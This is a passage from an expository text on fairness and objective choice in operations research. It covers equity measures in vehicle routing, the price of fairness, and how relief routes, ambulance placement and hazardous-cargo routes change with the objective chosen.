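The last plan has a range 2.65 units smaller than the one before it, but every driver travels 6 to 9 units farther. Adding total distance as a second objective does not rule out such plans, because a plan with the smallest range counts as Pareto-optimal however far the trucks drive. The mean absolute deviation gives a worse result. To lower the deviation from 0.23 to 0.22, it allows a plan with routes from 98.05 to 98.74, in which even the shortest route is longer than the longest route in the plan with the lowest total distance.

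The Gini coefficient can be misleading even for plans with low total distance. In the second plan in the table, lengthening only the middle route from 68.96 to 71.44 leaves the sum of the differences between routes unchanged, because the middle route moves further from the two shorter routes and equally closer to the two longer ones. The mean rises, however, so the coefficient falls from 0.1043 to 0.1036, and the software counts the detour as an improvement.

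Matl and colleagues call a plan *inconsistent* when some other plan has a smaller total and gives no driver a longer route, but scores worse on the fairness measure. They prove that a monotonic measure never produces such plans. Suppose plan Q has a smaller total distance than plan P and gives no driver a longer route. A monotonic measure cannot get worse when no driver's workload rises, so Q scores at least as well as P, and P cannot be Pareto-optimal for total distance and that measure. This holds whether Q reorders the stops on one of P's routes or assigns stops to different drivers.

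The proof allows some routes to grow. In instance 30, the min-max plan raises the lightest workload from 43.17 to 72.21 in order to relieve the drivers with the longest routes. The proof also relies on minimizing total distance as a second goal. If a planner minimizes only the longest route, any shorter route can contain a detour unless someone removes it afterwards.

Artificial equality also arises in other ways. Matl and colleagues cite a study of deliveries in Tenerife, by Melián-Batista and colleagues, in which software could equalize routes by adding needless waiting time. Rules that set a minimum length for every route can also make routes artificially equal, whatever the fairness measure. Researchers who decide where to build public facilities met the problem earlier. If the aim is to equalize people's distances to the nearest facility, the best plan may put every facility far from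 everyone.

A natural fix is to require each route to be the shortest tour of its own stops, a property called *TSP-optimality* after the travelling salesman problem. *Enforcing TSP-Optimality in Fair Vehicle Routing by Cutting Planes* (2026) is part of recent work that enforces it with cutting planes, extra inequalities that exclude unwanted plans. The requirement removes pointless detours, but the stops can still be badly divided among drivers. When Matl and colleagues imposed it on instance 30, the plan with the smallest range had routes between 98.69 and 100.82 units long. Every driver went about 25 units farther than under the min-max plan, while the range fell from 3.27 to 2.13.

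### How often the measures mislead and disagree

To test whether instance 30 was unusual, Matl and colleagues built 60 problems with 14 customers and two to five vehicles, small enough for a computer to list every feasible plan. Min-max and its lexicographic version each gave about four Pareto-optimal plans on average, all of them consistent. The other four measures gave 30 to 43, of which only 11 to 14 percent were consistent. Requiring each tour to be as short as possible roughly halved these larger sets, but about 70 percent of the remaining plans were still inconsistent.

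These shares overstate how often a dispatcher would end up with such a plan. Most inconsistent plans cost more than the lexicographic min-max plan, which already evens out the work, and few firms would pay that much. But some, like the Gini detour, are among the cheaper plans, and a modeller who sets a tight cap on the range may get one of the expensive ones without ever seeing the list.

Which plans are Pareto-optimal also depends on the fairness measure. Only about 14 percent of the plans in the study were Pareto-optimal under all six measures, and about 14 percent were Pareto-optimal under just one. Agreement was highest, at around 80 percent, between min-max and its lexicographic extension and between the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient. It was about 50 percent between the range and the mean absolute deviation. Matl and colleagues expect agreement to fall further in larger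 problems.

Fairer routes can add little to total cost. In the cheapest plans, the longest route was on average about twice as long as the shortest. Moving to the next cheapest sensible plan cut the gap between them by around 40 percent and raised total cost by around 2 percent. In instance 30, this change raises total cost by 0.4 percent. It shortens the longest route by 14 units but adds 15 to another driver's route, and that driver may not consider the change worthwhile.

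### Equal in what?

The analysis so far measured workload by distance, but drivers may care more about how many parcels they carry upstairs. Matl, Hartl and Vidal therefore compared three definitions of workload in *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing* (2018): distance or time on the road, the load carried, and the number of stops. Combining these with the six measures gives 18 fairness objectives. They found exact solutions to 40 problems with 20 customers and five vehicles, and approximate solutions to 70 larger problems with up to 200 customers and 50 vehicles.

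Which axioms matter depends on how workload is defined. If workload is the number of stops, the total is the same in every plan, so one driver's count can rise only if another's falls. Plans cannot be padded with extra work to look fairer, which makes monotonicity irrelevant and the range safe to use. The transfer principle, which compares only plans with equal totals, applies to every comparison. If workload is distance, the total varies between plans, so monotonicity is critical and the transfer principle rarely applies. The most common combination, a varying total with a non-monotonic measure, is also the one that causes problems.

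The choice of what to count as workload mattered more than the choice of formula. For a given workload, the six measures produced plans that overlapped a fair amount, but plans that were well balanced on one workload tended to be poorly balanced on the others. If two drivers have 40 stops each, one in a block of flats and the other among farms, their workloads are equal when measured by stops, even though one of them drives all day. A modeller probably thinks of filling in the workload column as data entry, but it appears to affect the plans more than the formula does.

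### Min-sum and min-max at their worst

A firm that minimizes total distance may wonder how badly it could treat its busiest driver. Bertazzi, Golden and Wang (2015), in *Min–Max vs. Min–Sum Vehicle Routing*, answered with a worst-case analysis. If there are k vehicles, the longest route in the min-sum plan can be up to k times as long as the longest route in the min-max plan. The proof is one line:

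longest(min-sum) ≤ total(min-sum) ≤ total(min-max) ≤ k · longest(min-max).

The longest route in a plan cannot exceed the plan's total. The min-sum plan has the smallest total there is. And the total of k routes is at most k times the longest of them. Arranged differently, the same facts show that the min-max plan can drive up to k times the minimum total distance:

total(min-max) ≤ k · longest(min-max) ≤ k · longest(min-sum) ≤ k · total(min-sum).

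With five trucks, minimizing total distance can make the longest route almost five times as long as necessary, and minimizing the longest route (min-max) can do the same to the total. A factor of five is the limit in both cases. Suppose five customers each live a mile from the depot on a different road, and side lanes between the roads are a few yards shorter than driving back through the depot. Minimizing the total sends one truck to all five customers, a trip of nearly ten miles, and leaves four drivers idle to save those few yards. The min-max plan gives each driver two miles. If the five customers instead live a few yards apart on the same street, a mile from the depot, one truck could serve them all in little more than two miles. Min-max sends all five trucks, for a total of ten miles, because a truck that makes two stops drives a few yards more than a truck that makes one.

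Bertazzi and colleagues conclude that each objective's best plan can be very poor by the other's standard, and that a planner should adopt min-max only with a good reason. The example that opened a 2014 talk by Bertazzi, Golden and Wang was much milder. Vehicles drove 2.2 percent farther in total under the min-max plan than under the min-sum plan, and the longest route was 23.3 percent shorter. For Instance 30, which has five vehicles, the theorem allows the min-max plan's total to be up to 400 percent higher than the min-sum plan's, but the actual difference is 8.6 percent.

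### The price of fairness

Customers and neighbourhoods receive benefits from a routing system, where drivers mostly carry burdens. The standard way to compare a fair division of benefits with the most productive one comes from Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*. The *price of fairness* is the share of the total benefit that a planner gives up by choosing the fair division:

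price = (highest possible total − total under the fair division) / highest possible total.

*Max-min fairness* raises the smallest benefit as far as possible, then the second smallest, and so on, with each party's benefit measured as a share of the most it could get. *Proportional fairness*, another standard, picks the division for which switching to any other would produce percentage gains and losses that add up to zero or less across all parties. A planner can find this division by maximizing the product of the parties' benefits. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem rests on the same idea.

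In a simple example, one van serves ten neighbourhoods, and the benefit to each is the share of its orders that arrive. Full service would take a third of the van's day for each of the three inner neighbourhoods and the whole day for each of the seven outlying ones. The highest possible total benefit is 3, which comes from serving the inner neighbourhoods completely and the others not at all.

Under proportional fairness, each neighbourhood gets a tenth of the van's day. The three inner ones receive 30 percent of their orders and the seven outer ones 10 percent, for a total of 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. Switching to the plan with the highest total would raise service by 233 percent in each inner neighbourhood and cut it by 100 percent in each outer one. These changes sum to zero, which satisfies the test for proportional fairness. The highest total is 3, so the price of fairness is 1.4/3, or 46.7 percent.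 Under max-min fairness, every neighbourhood receives an eighth of its orders, for a total of 1.25 and a price of 58 percent.

No set of ten parties with equal maximum benefits can make proportional fairness cost more than this example does. The reasoning is geometric. Any such problem fits inside a simpler one like the van's, with a single shared resource and a different cost of serving each party, that has the same proportionally fair division. The simpler problem can only have a higher maximum total, so the price in it is at least as large, and it is enough to search for the worst set of costs. In that worst case about √n of the n parties are cheap and together use up the resource, while each of the others would need all of it. The highest total is then √n and the fair total is 2 − 1/√n, which gives the bound of Bertsimas and colleagues,

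price of proportional fairness ≤ 1 − (2√n − 1)/n.

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) derives the exact bound on the price of proportional fairness among n parties when √n is not a whole number, as with ten neighbourhoods. The bound for max-min fairness, 1 − 4n/(n + 1)², was already exact.

| Number of parties | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, exact limit | Max-min fairness |
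|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |

The worst case for max-min fairness has different service times. Suppose a van has one day to serve ten neighbourhoods, of which five need a tenth of the day each and five need all of it. The total is the sum of the fractions of orders served in each neighbourhood. It can reach at most 5.5, when the van serves the first five in full and spends the remaining half-day on the others. Max-min fairness serves 2/11 of the orders in every neighbourhood, which lowers the total to 1.82. Proportional fairness keeps the total at 5.5, because it serves the first five in full and splits the remaining half-day among the other five.

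The percentages depend on the units chosen. Setting every neighbourhood's full service equal to 1 gives a hamlet the same weight as a suburb. If the planner counts parcels or hours saved instead, the parties' maximum benefits differ and the limits rise. The 2025 version of *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that the price of fairness is highest when one party could gain a great deal and all the others very little. It also shows that, for both kinds of fairness, the limit approaches 100 percent as the number of parties grows.

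A high price of fairness is, on its own, a weak argument against fairness. In the van example, the price is high because the most productive plan gives nothing to seven of the ten neighbourhoods. The 46.7 percent loss under the fair plan falls entirely on the three that had received everything, but the formula counts it as a loss to the whole system.

These bounds assume a fixed scale of benefits and a planner who can alternate freely between plans, which is impossible with a single relief trip. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) studies a prediction program that allocates scarce help between two groups of equal size. In this setting, a rule that satisfies a form of proportional fairness reaches at least about half as many people who need the help as the best unrestricted rule. For general measures of benefit, however, the loss from requiring fairness can be arbitrarily large.

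Dividing burdens equally can do even more harm. *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores* (2025) analyzes communities that must repeatedly choose among projects that burden somebody. Requiring exactly equal burdens can multiply the total burden by a factor that grows at least with the square of the number of people, and the largest individual burden by a factor that grows at least in proportion to that number. The person equality was meant to protect may end up worse off, as the drivers in instance 30 did.

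### Worst cases and ordinary days

A worst-case bound reflects the map and costs for which fairness does the most damage, but ordinary maps have many solutions with nearly equal costs. A customer who lives between two routes can usually move from the longer route to the shorter one for a small detour, which is probably why Matl and colleagues found so much balance for 2 percent extra cost. Their 60 problems had randomly scattered customers and at most five vehicles, which could have made balance look less costly than it usually is, but the later study found a low marginal cost for all 18 objectives on problems with up to 200 customers.

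*Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) cites a result that, under fairly restrictive assumptions, a max-min fair division of randomly drawn benefits has a total close to the highest possible when the problem is large. Planners can also require less than full fairness. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (2026) gives a procedure that meets its fairness requirement at half strength and guarantees a fixed share of the total possible without that requirement, though the guaranteed share is never more than three-eighths.

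These results don't show that the price of fairness is low everywhere. The random maps have nothing like the seven outlying neighbourhoods, but a rural postal district does. In the theorems, the price depends on how much the cost of serving different people varies, and a planner can check this before deciding whether the 2 percent or the 46.7 percent is the better guide.

Two of the six fairness measures, min-max and the range, depend only on extreme values. They give the same score to a plan that delays one driver by twenty minutes and a plan that delays half the town by twenty minutes, as long as somebody else has no delay. *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (2026) studies models of road traffic in which a central planner may send some drivers on slower routes to reduce total travel time. The established measures of unfairness in that field also depend only on extremes, such as the worst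 detour any driver takes.

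## Computer comparisons of objectives in disaster relief, ambulance services and hazardous cargo

The theorems on fairness bound how far two objectives can diverge on the worst map. To measure the divergence on a particular map, researchers keep the roads and demand fixed, change only the objective and compare the resulting plans. Much of this work concerns disaster relief, ambulances and dangerous cargo, where the choice of plan can lead to deaths.

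### Relief routes for the cheapest trip or the earliest arrival

*Routing for relief efforts* (Campbell, Vandenbussche and Hermann, 2008) examines what would happen if a relief agency used commercial software that minimizes cost. It takes the classic routing problems, with one truck or a fleet of limited capacity, and minimizes the latest or average arrival time instead of cost. It derives bounds on how late the cheapest routes can make deliveries and on how much the faster routes can add to the cost. It also uses experiments to find the kinds of map on which the plans differ most. *Decision-making tools for distribution networks in disaster relief* (Smilowitz and Dolinskaya, 2011) reports that the new objectives brought goods to people sooner and raised the cost of transport.

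Suppose a single truck serves every village and a direct trip never takes longer than a detour. Let M be the earliest time by which any route can reach every village. A truck that follows this fastest route and then drives straight home is back by 2M, because the last village is at most M from the depot. The shortest round trip takes no longer than that, so nobody on it waits more than 2M. It also takes at least M, so choosing the fastest route instead at most doubles the driving.

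Plans with the same driving time can differ widely in how long people wait for relief. Suppose ten villages lie an hour apart along a dead-end road, with the depot an hour before the first. Driving to all ten and back takes 20 hours. If the driver unloads on the way out, the average wait is 5.5 hours and the last village gets its supplies after 10. If she drives to the far end and unloads on the way home, the average wait is 14.5 hours and the last delivery comes after 19. Both plans take the same driving time, like the two directions of the loop in the four-point problem, so the villages could have much faster relief with no extra driving.

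The average wait can increase far more than the latest arrival time. If nine of the ten villages are next to the depot and the tenth is ten hours away, serving the nearby villages first gives an average wait of one hour, while serving the distant one first gives 19 hours, again with the same driving. Minimizing the average favours places close together near the depot, since one stop there shortens many waits, and isolated villages tend to come last. Minimizing the latest arrival time protects whichever village is served last. With several trucks, the gaps can grow with the size of the fleet, as in the worst cases of Bertazzi and colleagues.

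A planner might prefer to minimize the time a truck takes to reach a set number of places, but then has to choose the number. In *Uncertainty in relief supply distribution*, an undergraduate thesis, Bayles (2014) drew a map on which a truck that starts to the left reaches its third stop at time 6 and its fourth at time 7, while one that starts to the right reaches them at times 5 and 8. The truck should therefore start to the right if the target is three places and to the left if it is four. Bayles also asks whether to count places, since a truck could visit four towns with a hundred people in need each before it reached a city with ten thousand.

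Planners must also decide how to treat uncertain travel times. In another of Bayles's examples, a road takes 3 hours when dry and 7 when flooded, with a 60 percent chance of flooding. Planning with the expected time of 5.4 hours changes the best route. Bayles grants that no truck would take exactly 5.4 hours, but defends the average as a compromise between optimism and pessimism. A planner who uses it still takes a risk on behalf of the villages beyond the river, while one who plans for the worst case accepts longer trips on most days.

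### Too few supplies for everyone

After a large disaster, supplies often fall short of the need, so planners must decide how much each place receives as well as when. *Models for relief routing* (Huang, Smilowitz and Balcik, 2012) therefore distinguishes efficiency (the cost of a plan), efficacy (how quickly and sufficiently supplies reach people) and equity. It measures speed by weighting each arrival time by the amount of goods delivered.

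These goals can favour different plans. For example, a truck has 100 kits for two towns that need 100 each. One town is an hour from the depot, and the other is five hours farther along the same road. If the driver leaves all the kits in the near town, her round trip takes 2 hours and every kit arrives after one hour. If she leaves half in each town, her round trip takes 12 hours and the average kit arrives after 3.5. Efficiency and efficacy favour the first plan. Equity in the amounts delivered favours the second, though the far town still waits six times as long as the near one.

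Researchers differ on whether to equalize the amounts delivered or the arrival times. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya sorted models into *egalitarian* ones, which equalize some measure of service, and *utilitarian* ones, which maximize a total, and found that many models mix the two. Some minimize the latest arrival together with the total unmet demand. Others minimize the largest unmet demand of any place together with total travel time. In the two-town example, 100 people go without a kit under either plan, so a model of the first type leaves every kit in the near town if it times only the deliveries it makes. A model of the second type can split the load. Both types include a fairness term, so knowing that a model has one is not enough to predict where the kits go.

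Recent work uses more elaborate measures. *A Branch-and-Price Algorithm for Fast and Equitable Last-Mile Relief Aid Distribution* (Mostajabdaveh, Salman and Gutjahr, 2025) plans routes to deliver limited supplies to shelters, combining an efficiency goal with a measure of unequal shortage based on the Gini coefficient. The efficiency goal matters because the plain Gini coefficient of unmet demand is zero if both towns lack half their kits, and also if the truck never leaves and both lack everything. This is the failure of monotonicity again, and here a plan can score as more equal by leaving more people hungry.

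Relief workers' accounts of allocation were simpler than the models. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya interviewed 32 representatives of 21 organizations, and every allocation policy the interviewees described was egalitarian. But the equality applied only among the people an organization had decided to target, and organizations commonly began by choosing the most vulnerable. In Sudan, for example, Médecins Sans Frontières restricted food aid to the most malnourished children and their families. Organizations choose whom to target before any routing, so a model that starts from a list of delivery points treats that choice as settled.

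Published standards leave a similar gap. The Sphere Handbook, minimum standards that hundreds of aid organizations drew up together, calls for 2,100 calories a day per person and for aid according to need, but it gives no procedure for shortages. Some modellers turn such a minimum into a constraint, which works when there is enough to meet it. If the two towns must each receive at least 60 of the 100 kits, no plan meets the constraint, and the software returns no plan when the agency most needs one.

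Smilowitz and Dolinskaya think the right objective depends on the phase of the disaster. In the first days, they favour speed and quantity, because time spent assessing who needs what may be better spent delivering aid. They favour equality during the longer recovery, when hours matter less and political or social tensions make unequal deliveries harder to defend. This seems reasonable, though the most isolated villages would have to wait for fairness until it helps them least.

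### Ambulances and the nine-minute cut-off

Most models for deciding where to station ambulances maximize *coverage*, the share of calls an ambulance can reach within a fixed time. A common standard in North America is 90 percent of urgent calls within eight or nine minutes. In *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007) explained that planners like coverage because it is easy to explain to the public, many services already report it, and standard software can quickly solve the resulting problems. They argued that planners should instead maximize the expected number of survivors.

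Their evidence comes from medical studies of cardiac arrest outside hospital. One study, with data from Ontario, leads to the following estimate of a patient's chance of living to leave hospital when the ambulance takes t minutes:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.679 + 0.262t)).

| Response time (minutes) | Value with a nine-minute cut-off | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 28.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 12.0% |
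| 9 | 1 | 4.6% |
| 10 | 0 | 3.6% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.3% |

A nine-minute cut-off gives the same value to reaching a patient in one minute as in nine, although the patient reached in one minute is six times as likely to survive. Between nine and ten minutes the chance of survival falls by one percentage point, but the value drops from 1 to 0. The objective counts only the calls reached within the limit, so once a call has missed it, further delay doesn't change the total, as with late deliveries under an on-time quota. A dispatcher who followed the objective literally would leave a patient who had missed the limit waiting and send the next free ambulance to someone it could still reach in time.

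Erkut and colleagues used data from Edmonton, Canada, with 180 demand points, 16 possible station sites and only the most urgent calls. For each number of stations from 1 to 16, they computed the best sites under each of three objectives (coverage, average response time and expected survivors) and estimated how many patients would survive under each plan. The coverage plans had up to 7.7 percent fewer survivors than the best plan, and the plans with the lowest average response time had up to 23.5 percent fewer. The average-time plans did worse because a 20-minute response counts as twice as bad as a 10-minute one, although few patients survive either. Planners who minimize average time will lengthen some short responses, which could have saved lives, to shorten long ones.

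Under the coverage model, adding a station could reduce the number of survivors. When the number of stations rose from eight to nine, the model moved sites to bring outlying areas just inside the limit, and the gain there was smaller than the loss elsewhere. Thirteen stations covered the whole city, so a fourteenth added no coverage, while every additional station improved the survival model's result. The survival model also gave a more meaningful measure of a station's benefit. A tenth station meant 23 more covered calls in the coverage model and 15 more lives saved a year in the survival model, though the estimate of lives saved applies a survival curve for cardiac arrest to all of the most urgent calls.

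The study scored every plan by expected survivors, so the objective that maximizes survivors was bound to score best, apart from errors of approximation. The useful result is the size of the gap, which shrank as the models became more realistic. Real travel times vary, so a call near the limit may fall on either side of it. When Erkut and colleagues included this variation in the coverage model, the value of a call declined gradually with distance, much as survival does, and the gap averaged only 0.9 percent, with a maximum of 5.3 percent. They then also allowed for ambulances being busy with other calls. In 126 combinations of fleet size and workload, the survival objective did better in 43, coverage did better in 32, and the two tied in the rest.

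A service that cannot change its official target may therefore save most of the lives lost under that target by modelling its delays properly. Another reason to do so is that models omitting the delay before an ambulance sets off can severely overestimate how many calls a given number of vehicles will reach (Ingolfsson, Budge and Erkut, 2006, *Optimal Ambulance Location with Random Delays and Travel Times*).

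Erkut and colleagues also solved the problem with three different survival curves, to check whether their conclusion depended on the curve, and got the same sites every time. This agreement is weaker evidence because one curve is exactly half of another, and halving every chance of survival cannot change which plan has the most survivors. The more serious limit is that they had curves only for cardiac arrest, and a patient with a stroke or a broken hip may lose health at a quite different rate. They note that the usual cut-off has the same flaw, since it also derives from studies of cardiac arrest.

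### Rural patients

Erkut and colleagues illustrate the case for maximizing survival rather than coverage with two places, A and B, 18 minutes apart. Ten patients are at A and one is at B. With a nine-minute limit, the best site for a single station is halfway between them, where it covers all eleven. If the chance of survival falls extremely steeply with time, as they assume, a station at A saves more than 7,000 times as many people, though they call this example pathological. With the Ontario curve, the halfway station saves 0.5 patients on average and the station at A saves 3.4, almost seven times as many. But placing the station at A instead of halfway lowers the chance of survival of the patient at B from 4.6 percent to about 0.5 percent.

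A station in one of the towns still saves more patients than a halfway station if both towns have ten patients instead of ten and one. On average, the halfway station then saves 0.9 patients and a station in either town saves 3.4, so one additional patient would decide which town gets the station. Chances of survival drop fastest in the first few minutes, so a planner who maximizes survivors does better by putting the station very close to some people than fairly close to everyone.

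Harsanyi's argument for the best average supports the survival plan, but somebody who already lives at B has good reason to reject it. The cut-off also serves rural patients poorly. It protects those who live just inside the limit, but a remote farm that no station can reach in nine minutes adds nothing to the objective wherever the ambulances are.

Most official standards allow longer waits for rural patients. Erkut and colleagues gave the common North American targets as 90 percent of calls within 9 minutes in cities, 15 in rural areas and 30 in wilderness. Britain at that time had a single national target of 75 percent within 8 minutes, with a second target that allowed 14 minutes in cities and 19 in the country. They concluded that the people who set such standards had decided against equal access. They also cite Felder and Brinkmann's argument that saving a life costs more where few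 people live, so a service that gives everyone the same response time spends more per life in the country and in that sense values lives differently. But a service that spends the same per life everywhere gives people different chances of survival, so where population density varies, a planner can equalize the spending or the chances but not both.

For cardiac arrest, the location of ambulance stations may matter less than it seems. On the Ontario curve, a patient has about a 1 percent chance of survival at 15 minutes and almost none at 30, so a service could meet its rural and wilderness targets while saving hardly anyone. The most striking survival rates that Erkut and colleagues report come from casinos where security officers had learned to use defibrillators. Of the patients who got a shock within three minutes of collapsing, 74 percent survived, against 49 percent of those who got it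 later. Training neighbours to use defibrillators might help a remote village more than any choice of station site, but a model that only chooses station sites cannot consider that option.

### Which crew to send

Once the stations are in place, a dispatcher has to decide which crew answers each call. Sending the nearest crew to a minor call may leave a busy district without an ambulance when the next patient collapses. McLay and Mayorga (2013), in *A Dispatching Model for Server-to-Customer Systems That Balances Efficiency and Equity*, treat the problem as a *Markov decision process*, a model of a series of choices in which each one affects the chances of what comes next. Calls arrive one at a time, and the dispatcher learns each call's location and priority when it comes in. A linear program, which optimizes a weighted sum under linear constraints, then finds the dispatch policy that does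 best in the long run.

McLay and Mayorga add four kinds of equity constraint, two for patients and two for crews, and compare the policies that result. The patient and crew constraints can conflict. If the central crew is nearest to most calls, a rule that evens out the crews' workloads would sometimes send the suburban crew downtown instead, so a patient there would wait longer and the suburb would be without cover in the meantime. A rule that evens out patients' waits could leave the central crew with most of the work. A service that promises "equitable dispatch" would therefore have to specify whether it means equity for patients or for crews.

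Coverage models remain in use despite the criticism, sometimes with a safeguard. Hashtarkhani, Matthews and colleagues (2023), in *Where to place emergency ambulance vehicles*, applied one to real call data from a county in Iran and added a minimum level of service for all calls. This minimum gives remote patients a guarantee that neither a coverage objective nor a survival objective would give them, and how high to set it is a separate value judgment.

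### Three meanings of risk

Ambulance planners at least agree on the harm they want to prevent, but researchers who study hazardous cargo, such as petrol, chlorine or explosives, disagree about what "risk" should measure. Erkut, Tjandra and Verter (2007), in *Hazardous Materials Transportation*, list nine formulas for risk from the literature. The three simplest divide a route into segments, each with a probability p of an accident that releases the cargo and a number c of people close enough to be harmed by it.

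- *Expected consequence* is the sum of p · c over the segments, or the average number of people affected per trip.
- *Population exposure* is the sum of c, or the number of people who live within reach of an accident.
- *Incident probability* is the sum of p, or the chance of a release anywhere on the trip.

An example in their chapter has a northern and a southern route, each with two segments. On the northern route, both segments have an accident probability of 1 in 10,000, with 25 people near one and 75 near the other. On the southern route, the probability is 1 in 100,000 per segment, with 100 people near one and 400 near the other.

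| Measure | Northern route | Southern route | Safer route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected consequence | 0.01 | 0.005 | South |
| Population exposure | 100 | 500 | North |
| Incident probability | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | South |
| Most people in one accident | 75 | 400 | North |
| Risk to each resident | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | South |

A transport department would send the truck south to limit accidents, or north to limit the number of people near it. Neither route is simply the safe one, because the northern route exposes fewer people but, as the last row shows, puts each of them at ten times the risk.

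Erkut and Verter (1998), in *Modeling of Transport Risk for Hazardous Materials*, tested whether such conflicts are common on real roads by applying the competing formulas to shipments on the United States road network. They found that different formulas usually selected different routes, and that the best route by one formula could do very poorly by another. A carrier could therefore correctly report that it uses the route of least risk while sending its trucks past many more people than necessary.

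Expected consequence treats one accident that harms 100 people as equal to 100 accidents that harm one person each. Most people find the single disaster worse. A modeller can reflect this by raising c to a power α above 1 before multiplying by p, much as a dispatcher can square each customer's lateness. In the example, the southern route scores better until α reaches about 1.41, and above that the northern route does. At that value, an accident that affects 400 people counts about seven times as much as one that affects 100. Hardly anyone could tell by introspection whether seven is too high, so choosing an exponent is an awkward way to make a public decision.

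Other formulas use a confidence level instead of an exponent. *Value-at-risk* is the number of people harmed that a trip has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding. If the planner disregards the worst 1 in 20,000 trips, the value-at-risk is 75 people on the northern route and zero on the southern one, where accidents are rarer than that. If she disregards only the worst 1 in 200,000 trips, it is 75 in the north and 400 in the south. The best route therefore changes from the southern to the northern because of a setting that looks like a matter of statistical caution.

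Some formulas have flaws that nobody would defend. One of the nine divides the expected consequence by the probability of an accident, so making a road more dangerous can improve its score. Another is the exact version of expected consequence, which accounts for the trip ending at the first accident. Erkut, Tjandra and Verter describe a truck with a choice of two roads. On the first, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident near 10 people and then the same chance near 110,000 people, for an expected 11 people affected. On the second, it is certain to have an accident near 10 people. The second road scores better because the crash stops the truck before it reaches the crowd. Most researchers use a simplified sum that counts every segment as if the truck always reached it. This removes the reward for crashing early and barely changes the result at ordinary accident rates.

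The number of people "close enough to suffer" also needs a definition. Many studies draw a circle around the truck, with a radius of, for instance, 0.8 kilometres for flammable cargo and 1.6 kilometres if it can also explode. They count everyone inside the circle fully and ignore everyone outside it, much as the ambulance cut-off does with calls. This method can favour the wrong road when the cargo is a gas that drifts with the wind. In an example with propane and two roads around a city, it favours the road from which the wind would carry a leak into the most crowded district.

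Converting everything to money still requires choosing a value for a death. Erkut, Tjandra and Verter cite three American figures: about $913,000 from the highway safety agency in 1996 dollars, $2.8 million from the Department of Transportation and $3.61 million from the National Safety Council in 2003. The lowest covers medical, legal and workplace costs and lost productivity, while the highest also includes what people would pay to live longer.

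### Spreading the risk among zones

People along a highway often bear the risk of shipments that benefit only the towns at either end. If every truck takes the route with the lowest total risk, the same people bear it every time. Gopalan, Kolluri and colleagues (1990), in *Modeling Equity of Risk in the Transportation of Hazardous Materials*, addressed this by planning many trips together. Their model divides the region into zones and minimizes total risk while keeping the difference in accumulated risk between any two zones below a threshold. They solved it approximately, one trip at a time, on a realistic case from the Albany district of New York State. Using different routes on different trips could achieve a high degree of equity with a modest increase in total risk.

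The two routes in the earlier example show what such a constraint does. Suppose a company sends thirty trucks and treats the people along each route as one zone.

| Trips north | Trips south | Expected harm, north | Expected harm, south | Total | Risk per resident, north (per 100,000) | Risk per resident, south (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.030 | 0.135 | 0.165 | 30 | 27 |
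| 10 | 20 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 100 | 20 |

Sending ten trips north gives the two zones equal total risk and raises the combined risk by a third. But the northern zone has 100 people and the southern one has 500, so each northerner then bears five times the risk of each southerner. Sending three trips north makes the risk per person nearly equal and raises the combined risk by only 10 percent. This plan lowers each southerner's risk slightly, from 30 to 27 per 100,000, while raising each northerner's from zero to 30. When drawing the zone boundaries, before any equity constraint applies, the modeller chooses whether to make risk equal between zones or between residents.

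How much total risk rises when shipments are spread more equitably depends on the alternative routes available. Erkut, Tjandra and Verter report that Zografos and Davis (1989), who spread shipments by limiting how many could use each road, found an increase of up to 35 percent. Zografos and Davis used invented data, while Gopalan and colleagues used a real road network, which probably had several routes of nearly equal risk. Two case studies with different data and constraints cannot establish a general figure, but they show that a planner has to calculate the increase for the region in question.

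*Equitable Sequencing of a Given Set of Hazardous Materials Shipments* (1991) notes that the routes of Gopalan and colleagues balance the risk only once all the shipments are over. If the ten northern trips come first, the northern zone has borne all the risk by the tenth day, and an accident can happen on any day. Repeatedly sending one truck north and then two south keeps the gap between the zones from ever exceeding the risk of a single northern trip. Here the planner can increase equity without adding to the total risk, because only the order of the trips changes.

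Later work combines these ideas with a concern for disasters. In *Generalized Route Planning Model for Hazardous Material Transportation with VaR and Equity*, Kang, Batta and Kwon minimize value-at-risk over many trips and several kinds of cargo under equity constraints. They too tested their method on a case from the Albany district, and found that they could disperse the risk widely while keeping the value-at-risk under control. The repeated use of Albany makes the studies easy to compare, but the encouraging results come from one region's roads.

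Governments often let carriers choose their routes but close certain roads to dangerous loads. Closures cut the risk to residents but lengthen some carriers' trips much more than others, depending on where they start and finish. *Implications of Cost Equity Consideration in Hazmat Network Design* (2016) therefore proposes adding cost equity among carriers to the planning problem. Limiting the total increase in cost would not be enough, because one company could bear nearly all of it. Someone must then decide how much extra risk to residents is acceptable for a fairer division of costs among carriers.

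### Demand, behaviour and politics held fixed

All these comparisons treat demand in each place as fixed, which is often wrong in relief work. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya note that people move between areas in search of better relief and that crowded shelters can start epidemics, so a delivery plan can change the demand it was meant to serve. A village that the truck reaches last may be half empty because people have left for the town served first, but an experiment with fixed demand would still count the deliveries to the village as a success for equity.

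Supply is uncertain as well. Every organization in the interviews named at least one point in its supply chain where goods arrived late or went missing, and several blamed customs. A federal official said that in their experience the delays came from using resources to deliver the wrong kinds of goods. The difference between a 20-hour and a 22-hour tour may be small compared with this variation in deliveries. The models also leave out the resources needed to make aid fair. Organizations told the researchers that monitoring a population's needs and building ties with local leaders took significant resources. A small charity might do more good with a crude rule and an extra truck than with a fair plan that needs a survey first. Several modellers also tested their methods on the same road network, in the Suhum District of Ghana, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than if they had used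 separate data.

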